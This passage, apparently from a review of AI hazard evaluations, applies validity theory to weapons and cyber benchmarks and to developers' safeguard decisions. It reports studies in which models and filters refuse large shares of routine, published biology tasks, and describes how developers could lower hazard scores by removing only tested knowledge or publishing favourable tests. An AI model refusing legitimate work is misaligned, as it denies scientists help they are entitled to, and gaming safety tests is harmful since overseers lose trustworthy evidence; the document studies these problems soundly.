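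The rest of the dispute is mostly about what the word "validity" should cover. The education researchers James Popham and William Mehrens think effects matter but should not come under validity. Popham predicted that combining the two "will not be symbiotic, it will be septic". Mehrens worried that people would blame a sound measurement for a bad decision, and wrote, "If validity is everything, then validity is nothing." Messick worried instead that nobody would feel obliged to study effects if they fell outside validity.

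Newton and Shaw find good arguments on both sides of the debate over how to define "validity". They consider retiring the word, since almost everyone agrees on what a full evaluation of a test should include. That seems right, but if a law or company policy requires evidence of "validity", the definition determines whether anyone has to check what happens to users.

### What each view requires of a hazard test

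Suppose a model scores high on a biology test, its developer adds a filter, and the filter blocks vaccine researchers. Borsboom would ask only whether dangerous capability caused the high score. If it did, he would consider the test valid and attribute any fault to the filter. Popham and Mehrens would also judge the filter separately from the test.

Messick's judgment would depend on what caused the refusals. If the model scored high only because the questions test ordinary biology, he would count the refusals as evidence against the test. If the model really is dangerous, he would agree with the others that the refusals are a policy problem.

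Shepard would require more, because she judges a test by how well it serves its purpose. She uses an example from Kane, in which a college uses an algebra test to place students in calculus or a remedial course. This use is justified only if the remedial course works and high scorers would not do better in calculus if they took the remedial course first.

A hazard threshold similarly places models by assigning some to strong safeguards and the rest to ordinary ones. By Kane's reasoning, a developer needs evidence beyond a high score to show that the strong safeguards work and that adding them to models below the threshold would bring little benefit.

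*Consequential Validity and the Transformation of Tests*, an article about school testing, similarly argues that when a test drives policy, its validity depends on whether it achieves the policy's purpose. A hazard threshold is meant to prevent attacks, but nobody can count the attacks it prevented. Developers can at least test parts of the argument that a threshold works, such as how often a filter stops a dangerous request.

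### What developers took their scores to show

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. In 2025, it required ASL-3 for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. On May 22, 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, although it had not determined that the model had crossed this threshold. Anthropic said it could not clearly rule this out for Claude Opus 4, although it had done so for every earlier model.

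Anthropic strengthened its security against theft of Claude Opus 4's weights and added filters that block help with biological weapons, partly because of a trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring such a weapon. According to the model's system card, participants who used Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those who had only the internet.

| Decision | What the developer took its scores to show | Result if that was wrong |
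| --- | --- | --- |
| Meta releases Code World Model | It is no more dangerous than models that people can already download | Attackers keep a more dangerous model, because Meta cannot recall the copies |
| Anthropic protects Claude Opus 4 | Nobody can rule out that it gives significant help | Users put up with unnecessary filters until Anthropic relaxes them |
| OpenAI rates Astra "Critical" for cyber | It has reached a level of capability defined in company policy | Defenders and researchers face unnecessary restrictions |

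Anthropic could base its decision on weaker tests than Meta could. A flawed test can justify saying "we cannot rule this out", because its flaws are a reason for doubt. Meta needed tests good enough to detect any important difference between Code World Model and its rivals. Meta's decision was also the hardest to reverse.

Rating Astra as having reached the level was a stronger claim than Anthropic's, and the Zero Energy result later supported it. But any such rating turns a continuous score into a category, so a small error near the boundary can change what a company does. Shepard makes the same point about schools, where a test that decides students' placement needs greater precision at the cutoff. A developer would therefore learn more from adding questions at the difficulty of its threshold than from adding easy ones.

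### Lowering a score without lowering the danger

Shepard cites a large body of research showing that schools responded to high-stakes tests by moving teaching time to the tested subjects and to practice with the test's format, which inflated scores. AI developers have an incentive to lower scores instead, because a low hazard score makes it easier to release a model.

A developer can get a low score by removing only the knowledge the test covers. Suppose hazardous knowledge consists of 40 equally important topics and a public exam covers ten of them. If a developer removes those ten, the model will score no better than guessing but still have three quarters of the knowledge. Li and colleagues' unlearning method did better, because it also lowered accuracy on questions they had not published. Outsiders can check other developers' models this way only if someone keeps questions secret.

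Another way is to choose favorable tests. Suppose five tests each have a 30% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model, and their errors are independent.

| Rule | Chance of clearing the dangerous model |
| --- | --- |
| Run one test, chosen in advance | 30% |
| Run all five and publish only the lowest score | 83% |
| Run all five and require the model to pass every one | 0.2% |

If each of five independent tests has a 30% chance of clearing the model, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. Tests that share flaws would give less extreme figures, but it would still help if the developer named its tests and comparison models before seeing any results.

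A company may also benefit from a high cyber score, which may help it sell its model to defenders or impress investors, so a company that reports an alarming result is not necessarily being candid. Whether the company wants a high score or a low one, Shepard's remedy for inflated scores works. The remedy is to check scores against an outcome that practice with the test's format cannot improve, such as what people achieve with the model in a supervised trial.

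### Harms outside the tests

A hazard test can also change what people consider dangerous. Jacobs and Wallach quote the historian Ken Alder's remark that measures "are more than a creation of society, they create society". Wallach and colleagues point out that by choosing three social groups to study in their own test of demeaning language, they give every other group a lower priority, which could reinforce existing inequities.

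OpenAI's framework similarly limits "severe harm" to mass casualties and enormous economic losses. The harm from a model that helped criminals shut down a single hospital would probably not meet that definition, even if the patients suffered greatly.

Many AI ethics researchers object more broadly that attention to hypothetical catastrophes distracts from harms that AI companies already cause. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their coauthors made this argument in a public statement in March 2023, citing the exploitation of workers, data theft, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. A company with detailed weapons scores and no comparable figures for these harms could easily come to treat those scores as the measure of whether a model is safe.

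Dan Hendrycks, one of the researchers behind WMDP, answered this kind of criticism later that year by saying that societies can manage several risks at once. Safety researchers also argue that mass-casualty attacks need attention in advance because nobody can undo them. Some evidence supports Hendrycks. In survey experiments, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about catastrophic risks from AI did not make people less concerned about its present harms.

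Those experiments measured public opinion, though, and the critics' argument is stronger when applied to budgets. An evaluation team that spends a month on virology cannot spend the same month on discrimination in hiring. This does not make the virology score less accurate, but it would be a mistake to read a rating such as "Limited" biological risk as a judgment of the whole model.

### Biologists whom filters turn away

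The costs of safeguards against biological weapons fall mainly on people who use AI for biology. Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026), in *BioSecBench-Refusal*, measured some of these costs in July 2026. Fourteen specialists wrote two sets of tasks for AI agents:

- The 61 Routine tasks come from published research but often contain alarming words. One asks for small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, which resembles work on antivenom.
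- The 46 Red-Team tasks are fictional and hide a hazard in the attached data. One asks how to produce a protein whose sequence file, on inspection, turns out to describe a toxin.

Wintermute and colleagues ran every task three times on 16 pairings of a model with the software that lets it act as an agent. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on Routine tasks, which involve published research, and from 1% to 62% on Red-Team tasks, which contain hidden hazards. Nearly every pairing refused Routine tasks more often than Red-Team tasks. Anthropic's Opus models refused most often on both sets.

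Most refusals came from filters that the companies run separately from the model. OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of Routine tasks for GPT-5.5, and the model declined another 4%. Refusal rates for hazardous and legitimate tasks had a correlation of 0.91, so a combination of model and filter that refused many hazardous tasks usually refused a lot of legitimate work too. Wintermute and colleagues infer that the filters react to a request's wording rather than the biology behind it.

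This explanation is plausible, but the correlation is weaker evidence for it than it looks. The 16 combinations cover only ten models from four companies, and models from the same company may share a filter. The correlation could therefore largely reflect how cautious each company is.

Routine tasks drew more refusals partly because they were generally full of obvious warning words, which the specialists avoided when writing the Red-Team tasks. The results show that filters can miss a disguised hazard and block published science, but they do not measure how often biologists meet a refusal in ordinary work. Wintermute and colleagues work mainly for American Wetware and LatchBio, two biotechnology companies that may benefit if AI developers loosen their filters.

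Refusing a Routine task is not always a mistake. Wintermute and colleagues say these tasks are not perfectly safe and that each developer may reasonably decide how strict to be. The benchmark is more useful for checking whether a developer's models meet its stated aims. Anthropic said in 2025 that its ASL-3 measures should make Claude refuse only on a very narrow set of topics. Opus's refusal rates cast doubt on whether this is still true, although the tasks concentrate on sensitive biology and the study tested later models than Opus 4.

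The burden is uneven even among biologists. Laboratories have safety levels from 1 to 4, with stricter precautions at each level. From level 1 to level 3, the gap between refusals of Routine and Red-Team tasks widened, so the filters were least discriminating for work already done under tighter controls. Level 4 had too few tasks to draw a conclusion.

Refusals are also more disruptive for agents than for chatbots, because one refusal can end a long task. If a filter has an independent 5% chance of blocking each step of a ten-step task, about 40% of tasks will fail.

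A filter that examined the biology might avoid some of these problems. When Wintermute and colleagues asked agents to judge whether a task was acceptable instead of carrying it out, GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused 14.5% to 19.6% of Red-Team tasks, a small improvement from 13%. However, filters blocked so many requests that few judgments remained to study.

### Known users and unknown victims

In the healthcare and COMPAS cases, researchers could compare racial groups in the data to see who had been harmed. If a weapons test misses a danger, the victims could be anyone, and no dataset can identify them before an attack.

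By contrast, the drawbacks of strict safeguards can be recorded immediately. A filter can log each refusal, and a biologist whose request is refused can complain. Most of the evidence about effects will therefore count against strict safeguards, whether or not they are worth having. A company that counted only documented harms could keep loosening its filters until an attack took place.

Refusals can also harm people who are never identified. If a filter delays a biologist's antivenom research by even an afternoon, a future patient may miss out on a treatment and never know why. A stricter threshold misses fewer dangers but causes more false alarms. Test results alone can't determine where to set it, because that choice requires a value judgment about how to weigh the two kinds of error.

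Messick suggests comparing a proposed use of a test with the alternatives. One alternative to filtering everyone is to give verified scientists more access. Wintermute and colleagues say that a platform for verified life scientists should not have to meet the same standard as a public chatbot. They also point out that DNA suppliers' checks and laboratories' own oversight add protection.

Verification would have its own drawbacks, because students and independent researchers may find it harder to prove who they are. But a company could record whom it turned away, and fairness researchers could then use their usual methods to look for unequal treatment.

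### Using validity findings to argue against testing

Research on validity also has consequences. Desai and colleagues compared benchmarks and found that many safety tests with the same label disagree. They acknowledge that people could use their findings to argue against safety evaluation, but say they want to strengthen the tests.

The effect of such criticism depends on what a company does when it has no good evidence. Suppose critics persuade two companies to abandon a flawed biology test. The first company releases models unless a test shows danger, so it loses a possible reason to hold a model back. The second adds safeguards unless it can rule out danger, as Anthropic did with Opus 4, and can no longer use the test to justify going without them.

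Wallach and colleagues say that measurements need stronger evidence of validity when the stakes are high. A developer might cite this to dismiss a test as invalid when a high score would require expensive safeguards, but it could not then consistently rely on a low score from the same test. The same standard applies to low scores used to justify publishing a model's weights, which is much harder to reverse than adding safeguards.

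## Critics and evaluators who have applied the framework

Wallach and colleagues want strong evidence of validity when the stakes are high, but few people have looked for that evidence in weapons and cyber tests. Some of them only borrow the framework's vocabulary, others score tests against a checklist, and a few use data from real models to check validity through one or two of the framework's seven lenses. The most thorough approach would be to examine a single test through all seven.

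A small search of the research literature found no such validation of any weapons or cyber test. The search could easily have missed one, and companies or governments may have validated tests privately. Still, the result fits what Desai and colleagues write about AI tests in general: "few, if any, benchmarks have been validated using construct validity".

### Borrowing the vocabulary

Meta lists "construct validity" among the limitations of its tests. Reflection AI makes the same point without the term, writing that WMDP's chemistry questions measure knowledge relevant to chemical threats and do not directly test the ability to develop or use a chemical weapon. Caveats like these are accurate and useful, but they don't show how much difference the tests' omissions make.

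Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, apply the vocabulary to policy. They mainly criticize the US government for using the amount of computation used to train a model as a proxy for danger. President Biden's executive order on AI set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, although it justified the rule by the risk of weapons and cyber attacks. Regulators could measure computation more easily than danger, much as health systems could measure costs more easily than need.

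Gupta and Reddie argue that this proxy fails in both directions. The Ukrainian military uses models with only millions of parameters, far below any such threshold, while a huge model with no plausible military use can exceed it. Ren and colleagues found that training computation closely tracked scores on WMDP's biology questions, which seems to support the threshold. However, those scores are also a proxy, and the results come from general chat models, whereas Gupta and Reddie are worried about small specialized systems.

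One proposal defines weaponization by intent and capability. An AI system would count as weaponized if someone deliberately uses it to cause physical, digital or psychological harm or to gain an asymmetric advantage in conflict, if it is immediately capable of having those effects, or if it "materially" helps cause them. This definition is more explicit than a computation threshold, but two evaluators could interpret "materially" differently, as they could "material factor" in Meta's framework.

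Gupta and Reddie want officials to treat weaponization benchmarks as "measurement claims". They think whoever builds a test should state which construct it measures, what it leaves out and how far its results generalize. By this standard, they find that WMDP mainly measures knowledge, not the ability to carry out a procedure. A model could answer detailed questions about chemical precursors without being able to design a workable synthesis. Li and colleagues largely accept this objection about content validity, so it counts mostly against anyone who would regulate models by their WMDP scores.

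The replacement tests that Gupta and Reddie suggest, but have not run, also have validity problems. Their chemistry test would score a model's designs partly by predicted toxicity, which is another proxy, and evaluators could hardly make the compounds to check the predictions. Their cyber test would use existing collections of vulnerable code, which may have been in the model's training data.

Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, survey 373 studies on AI evaluation and safety. They describe content, convergent, discriminant and predictive validity, and argue that misleading benchmarks and badly behaved models are related problems, because in both cases developers improve a proxy without knowing whether the thing it represents has improved. They also audit public documents about ten models, and keep capability, robustness and disclosure separate instead of combining them into one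 safety score. They call the audit exploratory, and it does not validate any test.

The most practical part of the survey for hazard evaluations is a list of what a safety test has to specify before anyone can interpret its score:

- which behavior counts as harmful
- what access the attacker has
- how many attempts the attacker gets
- who judges the responses, and what counts as a refusal
- how often the safeguards block harmless requests
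- the exact model version, settings and tools

Changing one of these can change what the score means. For instance, if an attack works 2% of the time and the attempts are independent, someone who makes 50 attempts has a 64% chance of at least one success. One evaluator could report 2% and another 64% for the same model.

The survey also cites a study in which small changes in prompt format moved one older model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Ulurmak and Kurban note that this evidence comes from capability tests, and they reasonably regard it as a reason to check safety tests for the same weakness.

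### Nine cybersecurity tests rated on a checklist

Raldua Veuthey, Majid and colleagues (2025) rated the quality of nine sets of cybersecurity questions using *MEQA*, a checklist for question-and-answer benchmarks. MEQA grew out of hackathons at Apart Research, an AI safety organization, and has 44 sub-criteria, each scored from 1 to 5, under eight headings. The paper cites Jacobs and Wallach.

| Criterion | Sub-criteria | What raters look for |
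| --- | --- | --- |
| Memorization robustness | 5 | Questions that a model is unlikely to have seen in training |
| Prompt robustness | 4 | Several wordings of each question, with an analysis of the differences |
| Evaluation design | 2 | Separate scores for separate qualities, on a suitable scale |
| Evaluator design | 6 | Qualified graders with clear instructions |
| Reproducibility | 8 | Public code, data and prompts |
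| Comparability | 5 | The same setup for every model |
| Validity | 8 | Realistic, representative tasks that measure what they claim to |
| Reliability | 6 | Repeated runs, confidence intervals and agreement between raters |

Three people independently rated the benchmarks on a five-point scale. They gave identical scores on more than 80% of the sub-criteria and never differed by more than one point. That is good agreement, although the 80% figure is not corrected for chance agreement.

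GPT-4o also rated the benchmarks and tended to match the human raters, particularly when it gave a 1 or a 5. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the prompt explained how well the benchmark met each sub-criterion. GPT-4o only had to turn that explanation into a number, which is easier than assessing a benchmark from scratch. It also gave inflated scores when the benchmark's makers described their work in a positive tone.

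| Mean score out of 5 | Benchmark | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.6 | HarmBench-Cyber | 1.3 |
| 3.5 | WMDP-Cyber | 1.6 |
| 3.4 | CyberSecEval 2 | 1.5 |
| 3.2 | CyberSecEval 1 | 1.4 |
| 3.2 | SecEval | 1.4 |
| 2.9 | SEvenLLM-Bench | 1.0 |
| 2.8 | CyberMetric | 1.2 |
| 2.7 | SECURE | 1.1 |
| 2.7 | SecQA | 1.2 |

The standard deviation measures how much a benchmark's scores vary between sub-criteria. WMDP-Cyber's is large for a five-point scale, so it scored very well on some sub-criteria and very badly on others. Most of the nine benchmarks scored well on reproducibility and comparability but poorly on prompt robustness and reliability.

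The overall scores combine validity with other qualities, such as reproducibility, that an irrelevant test can also have. Only eight of the 44 sub-criteria concern validity. If all 44 count equally, a benchmark with the lowest possible mark on every validity item and full marks on everything else would average 4.3, well above the best of the nine. Averaging the sub-criteria is the same mistake in structural validity as averaging a hazard test's results over steps that an attacker cannot skip.

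One comparison in the detailed results suggests that this matters in practice. CyberSecEval 2's test of whether a model can exploit vulnerabilities scored 3.3, below WMDP-Cyber's 3.5, even though exploiting a vulnerability is much closer to an attack than answering a multiple-choice question. The two leading benchmarks, HarmBench and WMDP, have similar scores but are not substitutes, because HarmBench tests whether a model refuses harmful requests and WMDP tests its knowledge.

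The validity items cover face, substantive, convergent and discriminant validity, along with representative data, elicitation, consistency between metrics and realistic tasks. None covers predictive, hypothesis or consequential validity by name. The convergent validity item comes closest to predictive validity, because benchmarks get high marks on it only if their scores correlate strongly with success in practical tasks. But the raters judged each benchmark's design and did not test any predictions.

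The checklist also fits weapons tests awkwardly. A test that keeps dangerous questions secret gains points for memorization robustness but loses points for reproducibility, which requires public data. Raldua Veuthey and colleagues present their work as a proof of concept and hope to expand it beyond question sets, which would be necessary to cover most current cyber evaluations.

### Reviews of hundreds of benchmarks

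*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 articles that introduced tests for language models. The team started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences, filtered them by keyword and with an AI model, and had 29 experts code the rest. The paper takes its account of validity from the same psychological literature as Jacobs and Wallach, including Cronbach and Meehl, Messick, and Campbell and Fiske.

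| Practice | Share of articles |
| --- | --- |
| Define what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Present evidence that the benchmark is valid | 53.4% |
| Compare results with those of similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| Give a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Use complete real-world tasks | Less than 10% |

Of the definitions that articles did give, 47.8% were for concepts that researchers define in different ways or have not clearly defined.

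Only 23 articles in the review by Bean and colleagues, about 5%, compared their benchmark results with results from a more realistic setting, which is the review's closest finding to predictive validity. Bean and colleagues write that 31.2% of articles made such a comparison, but according to their detailed counts, most of these were 119 benchmarks that the reviewers already considered realistic. Evaluators of weapons tests are therefore not unusual in lacking this evidence, though they have more reason to want it.

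These figures have some measurement error. Two reviewers coded each of 46 randomly chosen papers, and their average agreement after correcting for chance was 0.52, well below the 0.80 that Caban proposes for grading that decides whether a company deploys a model. That is enough agreement to show that statistical testing is rare, but too little to make small differences between the percentages reliable.

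About 8% of the articles (roughly 36) dealt with alignment, and these often tried to measure contested ideas such as harmlessness. The main results do not report weapons or cyber tests separately. The review also excludes benchmarks that companies release without formal peer review, which is how developers publish many of their hazard evaluations.

It does praise one hazard evaluation, the 2024 paper *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* by Phuong and colleagues, for defining its concept clearly before designing tasks. Phuong's team also repeated its trials and found that the highest scores came from answers the models rarely gave, so the models could do the tasks but usually didn't. An average would hide these rare successes, which matter in a hazard test because an attacker can keep trying.

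Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, looked only at safety tests. They coded 210 of them and advise readers to treat the exact counts as indicative:

- 170 tested only for kinds of risk that their designers already knew about.
- 166 relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates.
- 143 used isolated, single-turn exchanges.
- 79 based their definitions or proxies on an established framework, a regulation or a social standard.
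- 72 specified which risks they did not cover.

The first and last findings concern content validity. The second concerns structural validity, since a pass rate counts a mildly rude reply and a usable weapon design as one failure each. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of these gave a principled reason for the levels they chose. Yu and colleagues similarly criticize HarmBench, which MEQA's raters had scored highly for its cyber questions, because its single attack success rate combines very different kinds of harm.

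They describe safety scores as a "proxy of a proxy". A designer first reduces safety to a set of prompts, then reduces the model's responses to a number. They suggest correcting part of this by accounting for how often people make each kind of request:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries

Claude 3 Haiku refused 80.6% of test prompts about violence and extremism, and such requests made up 0.79% of queries in a set of real conversations. The formula therefore gives a frequency of 0.194 × 0.0079, or about 0.0015. (Yu and colleagues print a figure more than seven times higher, apparently by mistake.) For self-harm, where the refusal rate was 98%, the formula gives about 0.00001, so the two frequencies differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

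This is a sensible correction for common harms, but using it alone on weapons tests would be a mistake. If one query in ten million came from someone trying to build a weapon, and a model refused 99% of them, the estimated frequency would be one in a billion. A developer might conclude that the risk was negligible, although a single success could kill thousands of people. Yu and colleagues do say that risk should combine likelihood with severity, but the formula doesn't cover the number of attackers or how much the model's answer helps them, which account for nearly all the uncertainty for weapons.

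### Checking one or two lenses with data

Only a few groups have tested validity by collecting scores. Desai and colleagues compared benchmarks with one another, and Jin and colleagues compared an AI judge with human experts. Neither group tested whether the scores predict what people can do with a model.

WMDP has come closest to a full validation. Li and colleagues, Ren and colleagues, and Desai and colleagues have each checked it in some way, but nobody coordinated the studies. They used different sets of models, ranging in size from two to 53, so their results are hard to combine. The largest gap is in predictive validity, because no study has compared many models' WMDP scores with how much each model helps people in a laboratory.

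### Critics who raise validity objections in other words

In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) reviewed the evidence that AI increases biological risk and concluded that the models of the time did not pose an immediate risk. That conclusion is now out of date, but their criticism of the methods is still useful.

Researchers applying the framework examined four early studies of whether language models help people plan a biological attack. In the first, three small groups of students used chatbots, with no comparison group using only the internet, so the study could not measure uplift. RAND later ran a trial with 45 participants, and OpenAI ran one with 100. Both included an internet-only group, and neither found a statistically significant effect. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 but did not publish enough detail to judge whether the effect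 was significant.

Gryphon Scientific, an outside contractor, was involved in all three later studies. Peppin and colleagues mention this as a limitation. In the framework's terms, it weakens convergent validity, because the trials' similar results could partly reflect a shared way of designing tasks or marking plans.

They object more broadly that access to information is only an early stage of an attack. They want tests to cover the whole chain, including materials, laboratory skill and the release of an agent, which is an objection about content validity. They also want experiments with clear controls and more realistic conditions, and studies of whether better information leads to success in later stages, which are requests about predictive validity. The 2025 laboratory trial with novices has since tested part of the link between information and later success, but it did not settle the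 question.

For the research organization Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) examined eight AI companies' biological tests in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. They judged the Virology Capabilities Test more informative than WMDP, whose questions often resemble a science quiz. They also criticized ProtocolQA, which asks a model to find errors its designers inserted into published laboratory protocols, because real errors may be different and an attacker could read the correct protocol. Both criticisms concern content validity.

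Ho and Berg also found a puzzling threshold in Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4. Participants with only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic set its threshold for significant additional risk at five times that baseline, or 125%. If the scale stops at 100%, no model could reach the threshold, however dangerous it was. The scale may go higher, but Anthropic did not publish its range, so outsiders can't tell. This is a failure of face validity that Anthropic might have resolved by adding one sentence to the report.

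Despite these criticisms, Ho and Berg largely agreed with Anthropic's decision to add safeguards. They reasoned that the tests did not provide strong evidence of danger but left too much uncertainty to rule it out.

They also doubted that laboratory trials would settle everything. A trial could overestimate uplift if the task is too easy or the organizers provide equipment that an attacker would struggle to get. It could underestimate uplift if participants have less time or motivation than a real attacker. So although a trial with human participants is the best available criterion for validating an exam, the trial's validity must also be checked.

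The blog post *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* describes a similar dispute about exams. Some people think models are close to being able to teach terrorists because they score among the top 1% of Biology Olympiad contestants. Others reply that such tests only measure recall of facts anyone could look up. The discussion of the post also covers a trial in which people do well both with and without AI. This would mean that the task is worryingly easy, but that restricting AI models would do little to reduce the danger. The AI group's high score would be accurate but a poor reason to restrict the models, which is a matter of consequential validity for those who accept that concept.

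Zhang's complaint about undefined attackers concerns a fault in the systematized concept. He would require evaluators to describe the attacker before seeing any results, which he compares to the plans that medical researchers publish before a trial. Some test designers already build such checks into their work. Liu and colleagues, for example, recommend basing threat models on past attempts at bioterrorism as well as on what new technology may allow.

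### Official interest in validity

Governments increasingly refer to benchmarks in their rules. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025), which announced the review by Bean and colleagues, notes that the EU AI Act calls for risk assessments based on "appropriate technical tools and benchmarks". Anyone applying that phrase must decide what makes a benchmark appropriate, and the seven lenses are one way to do so.

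According to Ulurmak and Kurban, a review by the European Commission's research service identified nine systemic issues in AI benchmarking, including failures of construct validity, misaligned incentives and the risk that developers will game the tests. In the United States, Gupta and Reddie want CAISI, the government center that has already searched its records for cheating, to design "validity-tested benchmarks" for weapons and cyber capabilities. They also want it to run the tests on secure public computers so that companies do not control the evidence about their own models.

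A reporting rule such as STREAM is easier to adopt than a validity rule. It could help outsiders find problems such as the unexplained 125%, but it would not stop a company from using a poor test.

### How far each attempt goes

The table sorts the attempts by the kind of evidence they use. It lists a lens if the researchers discussed it or raised an objection that amounts to it, even if they used another name.

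| Who | What they examined | What they did | Lenses involved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | Its own biology and cyber tests | Named validity as a limitation | Content |
| Gupta and Reddie | WMDP and computation thresholds | Criticized the proxies and proposed new tests | Content, consequential |
| Ulurmak and Kurban | 373 studies and public records on ten models | Surveyed the research | Content, convergent, discriminant, predictive |
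| Peppin and colleagues | Four studies of help with planning biological attacks | Reviewed the methods, outside the framework | Content, convergent, predictive |
| Ho and Berg | Eight companies' biological tests | Reviewed public reports, outside the framework | Face, content, predictive |
| Raldua Veuthey and colleagues | Nine cybersecurity question sets | Scored the designs on a checklist | Face, content, convergent, discriminant; also reliability |
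| Bean and colleagues | 445 language-model benchmarks | Coded the articles | Face, content, convergent, predictive; also reliability |
| Yu and colleagues | 210 safety benchmarks | Coded the benchmarks | Content; also reliability |
| Jin and colleagues | Twelve models on chemistry and biology | Collected scores and expert grades | Discriminant; also reliability |
| Desai and colleagues | 56 benchmarks, including WMDP | Ran 53 models | Convergent, discriminant |

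Content validity appears most often, partly because a critic can assess it by reading a test's documentation. The studies that collected new scores focus on reliability or on agreement between tests. None of the ten collected evidence of predictive validity for a weapons or cyber test, though some exists outside this group, in the trials with human participants and the comparisons with Zero Energy.

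### Why nobody has published a full validation

Cost is a convincing explanation for the lack of predictive evidence. Ho and Berg expect laboratory trials to be too expensive to run for every new model, and suggest that companies might manage one at regular intervals, such as every six months. The 2025 trial would have needed roughly 320 people per group to detect a doubling in success. At that group size, testing five models and one group without AI would take about 1,900 people. Even then, the trial might not detect the differences between the models, which is necessary for validation.

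Some of the missing checks need little time or money, so the resources required don't explain their absence. Applying the MEQA checklist with GPT-4o took about ten minutes on an ordinary laptop. Correlating scores from a biology exam and a general exam takes little work beyond running both, which many developers already do for each new model.

A second explanation is that evaluators have nothing suitable to check their scores against. Yu and colleagues unintentionally provide good evidence for this. As an example, they estimate that a company running a medium-sized service might pay roughly $10,000 a year because its model breaks copyright. They combine a benchmark's failure rate with records of how often infringement leads to a lawsuit and how much courts award. No comparable records exist for AI-assisted biological attacks. The explanation applies less to cyber evaluators, who can check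 their scores against results on realistic networks and previously unknown flaws in real software.

Secrecy also makes validation harder, because outsiders cannot check the coverage of questions they cannot see. Ho and Berg accept that companies have to withhold some details, but they doubt that this need explains all of the secrecy. Anthropic, for example, left out the range of a scoring scale, though it would be of no use to an attacker. As far as Ho and Berg knew, four of the eight companies (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had not released any information about whether they tested for biological risk. They point to incentives as another cause, since a company that finds a dangerous capability may have to delay a release or add safeguards.

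The last explanation is that people who study validity and people who test AI models for weapons risks rarely read one another's work. Peppin and colleagues found little cross-citation between AI safety papers and research on managing biological risks, and Ulurmak and Kurban write that research on benchmark validity and AI safety has usually developed in parallel. Both are impressions from wide reading, not based on citation counts.

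The separation is getting smaller. Peppin and colleagues published their paper at FAccT, the main conference on fairness in computing, and Gupta and Reddie wrote theirs for the same community. Bean and colleagues' review has 42 authors, including Deborah Raji, known for her work on auditing AI systems for bias, and researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, which runs some of the most demanding cyber tests. These people already work together on general benchmarks, so a lack of contact explains less and less well why nobody has validated a weapons test in the same way.
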